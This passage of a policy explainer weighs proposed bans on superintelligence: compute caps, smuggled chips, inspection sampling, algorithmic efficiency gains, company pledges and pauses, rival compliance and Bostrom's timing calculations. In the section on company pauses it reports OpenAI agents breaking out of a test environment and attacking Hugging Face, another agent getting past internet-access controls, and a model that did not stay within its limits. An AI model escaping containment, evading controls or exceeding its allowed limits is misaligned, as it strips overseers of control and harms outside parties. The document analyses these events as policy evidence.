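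Chips that are already in use are a bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 2,900 of them could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 100 days. The smuggled chips may therefore have been enough for dozens of forbidden projects.

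The MIRI cap is ten times lower, so about 290 chips could exceed it in the same time. They would draw roughly half a megawatt, about as much as 400 American homes, and would be hard to spot by satellite. The draft therefore requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

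At registered sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. They could start with a random sample. If a secret project uses a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of examining at least one that belongs to the project is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are working on, so that inspectors could tell forbidden training from permitted work. The owner would have to show inspectors a training history that reproduced those records. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one used by a project that ran on 1% of the chips. These inspections would give a treaty on AI much stronger checks than the Biological Weapons Convention has, but only for chips that inspectors know about.

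The British draft would also let inspectors enter business premises and test an AI system without letting the company watch, because a company that saw the test questions could train its system to pass. Inspectors could not use this power to enter private homes, so it would not cover a cluster small enough to keep in one.

Some Americans want to limit computing power by restricting data centres. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. Landes reports that in November American communities passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, mostly because of electricity bills and noise. Such measures may slow AI companies, but a company can build in another town or country.

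### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If their methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a cap of *C* operations allows as much useful work after *t* years as

*C* × *g*^*t*

operations would allow with today's methods. When *g* is 3, the same compute does the work of 243 times as much after five years. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21.

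Estimates of *g* vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. In a post that December, Scher suggested that the rate might be 60-fold for developers catching up with a result someone else had already achieved.

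| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain after five years | Time for a cap of 10^24 to allow the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 20-fold | 7.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 181-fold | 4.4 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1,024-fold | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 4,096-fold | 2.8 years |
| Scher, catching up | 60-fold | 780-million-fold | 1.1 years |

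Scher's rate almost certainly could not continue for five years under a ban. Developers catch up partly by training their models on the answers of better ones, and a ban would stop anyone from releasing better ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains appear only in large training runs and small models have improved much more slowly. That would help a ban, because people evading it would mostly have to work on a small scale.

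A hidden set of 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. If the threefold rate did apply to small clusters, however, then after five years of progress those operations would achieve as much as nearly 5 × 10^25 do with today's methods, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4. Nobody thinks GPT-4 was a superintelligence, but the cap would have allowed the owner of a few computers to match what had recently required an industrial project.

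The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason. A cap alone would slow some of this work, since researchers test new methods by training models, but mathematicians can find improvements with very little equipment. Governments would have to monitor the relevant experts, protect people who report illegal projects and stop journals from publishing some results. This is much less intrusive than universal surveillance, but it comes close to the limit on certain kinds of knowledge that Joy asked for in 2000.

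ControlAI's draft prohibits automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the methods or design the experiments without a person approving each stage. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the American bill would also ban systems that can modify their own functions. Automated research could greatly increase *g*, because it would no longer depend on how many scientists a company could hire. But these bans still allow most human research, so they would only delay the erosion of a cap.

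### What companies did without a law

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training or delay releases if its models outpaced its safety measures, as *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes. Meta and OpenAI promised in 2025 to stop development in similar circumstances.

Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under this rule, a company in a close race has no obligation to stop, even though that is when it is most tempted to take risks. But if Anthropic had stopped alone, less careful companies might just have overtaken it, which is More's objection to a ban that only careful people obey. The change also shows that a company's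 promise offers little assurance if the company can rewrite it.

OpenAI did pause several times later that year. In July a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

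On 20 September another agent got past OpenAI's controls on internet access. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would pause further training of its most capable models, and any use that let them operate other software, until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

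These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt profitable work when its own systems visibly misbehave. They are much weaker evidence that companies would stop for years because of a danger that had not yet appeared. OpenAI decided when each pause began and what would end it, and could expect to resume before its rivals had made much progress.

### Would rivals comply?

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. If they meant it, they are like rivals in a game where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A law would help by making domestic competitors less likely to cheat. But an American law cannot bind a Chinese company, and Trump describes the contest with China as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call reports that people in the technology industry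 oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

Miotti answers that superintelligence threatens every country, including the one that builds it. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have their own reason to stop. Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements, and the Sanders–Casar bill adds export controls to pressure countries that refuse. The controls would work best while American and allied companies make the most advanced chips. China is developing its own chip industry, so this advantage may shrink.

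Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went further, writing in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. The threat of a strike could deter a small country, but attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. A treaty that includes the United States and China would therefore depend mostly on both governments wanting it to last.

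The British bill would do little by itself. It applies to activity in the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind could avoid it by moving its London staff abroad, though not by just renting American chips for a project that they designed in London. Sobel presents the bill as a way to make the government confront the danger and raise it during Britain's G20 presidency. This seems a reasonable aim, since the first countries to ban a technology can help start a treaty even when they cannot stop anyone else from developing it.

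### Is there anything to stop?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than try to keep AI in a few hands. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

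Several people who build these systems are much more worried. Mondaq quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a software engineer at Google DeepMind called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome". They know the technology well, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate such odds. The July attack is firmer evidence. It shows that developers can lose control of their systems, but not that a more capable system would try to kill people.

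Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has taken a position between these views. It believes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it is "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes its finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems.

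Sceptics and campaigners disagree more about the precautions than about banning superintelligence itself. If LeCun is right that language models cannot become superintelligent, forbidding companies to turn one into a superintelligence would not stop them from doing anything they could otherwise do. But a low cap on compute would still stop them from building better translators and coding assistants. The case for a cap therefore depends far more on how likely the danger is than does the case for banning a system that can overpower a government.

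### What delay would cost people now alive

Casar says his bill would leave room for AI to produce medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports this claim. Its training took fewer than 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of MIRI's cap, and the work behind it won a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. But some later discoveries may require more general systems, and a superintelligence might find cures that no specialised program could.

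Bostrom weighs this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability *p* that it kills everyone instead, building it gives them more years on average than never building it if

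(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *p* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence that spares people will also cure ageing. It also treats a small chance of an immensely long life as better than an ordinary life, which many people would reject. Bostrom considers models in which extra years gradually matter less, and still finds that people should often accept a high risk.

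This comparison is between building superintelligence and never building it, so it bears most directly on a permanent ban. A temporary halt requires a different calculation. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If a year's delay reduces the risk by *r*, and the only aim is for as many people now alive as possible to reach a safe superintelligence, waiting is worthwhile if

0.9925 × (1 − *p* + *r*) > 1 − *p*

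If *p* is 50%, *r* must be at least 0.38 percentage points. If McAleese is right in guessing that a year of safety research removes about one percentage point of risk, the delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. If research removed only 0.1 points, the delay would not. The case for waiting also weakens over time, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

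Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards a very capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Researchers could study the real system during the pause instead of guessing about it in advance. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His plan also requires developers to stop when the most powerful technology ever built is almost ready and rivals may be close behind.

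For anyone who also counts future generations, Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* would justify a far longer halt, provided that the halt made the transition to superintelligence safer.
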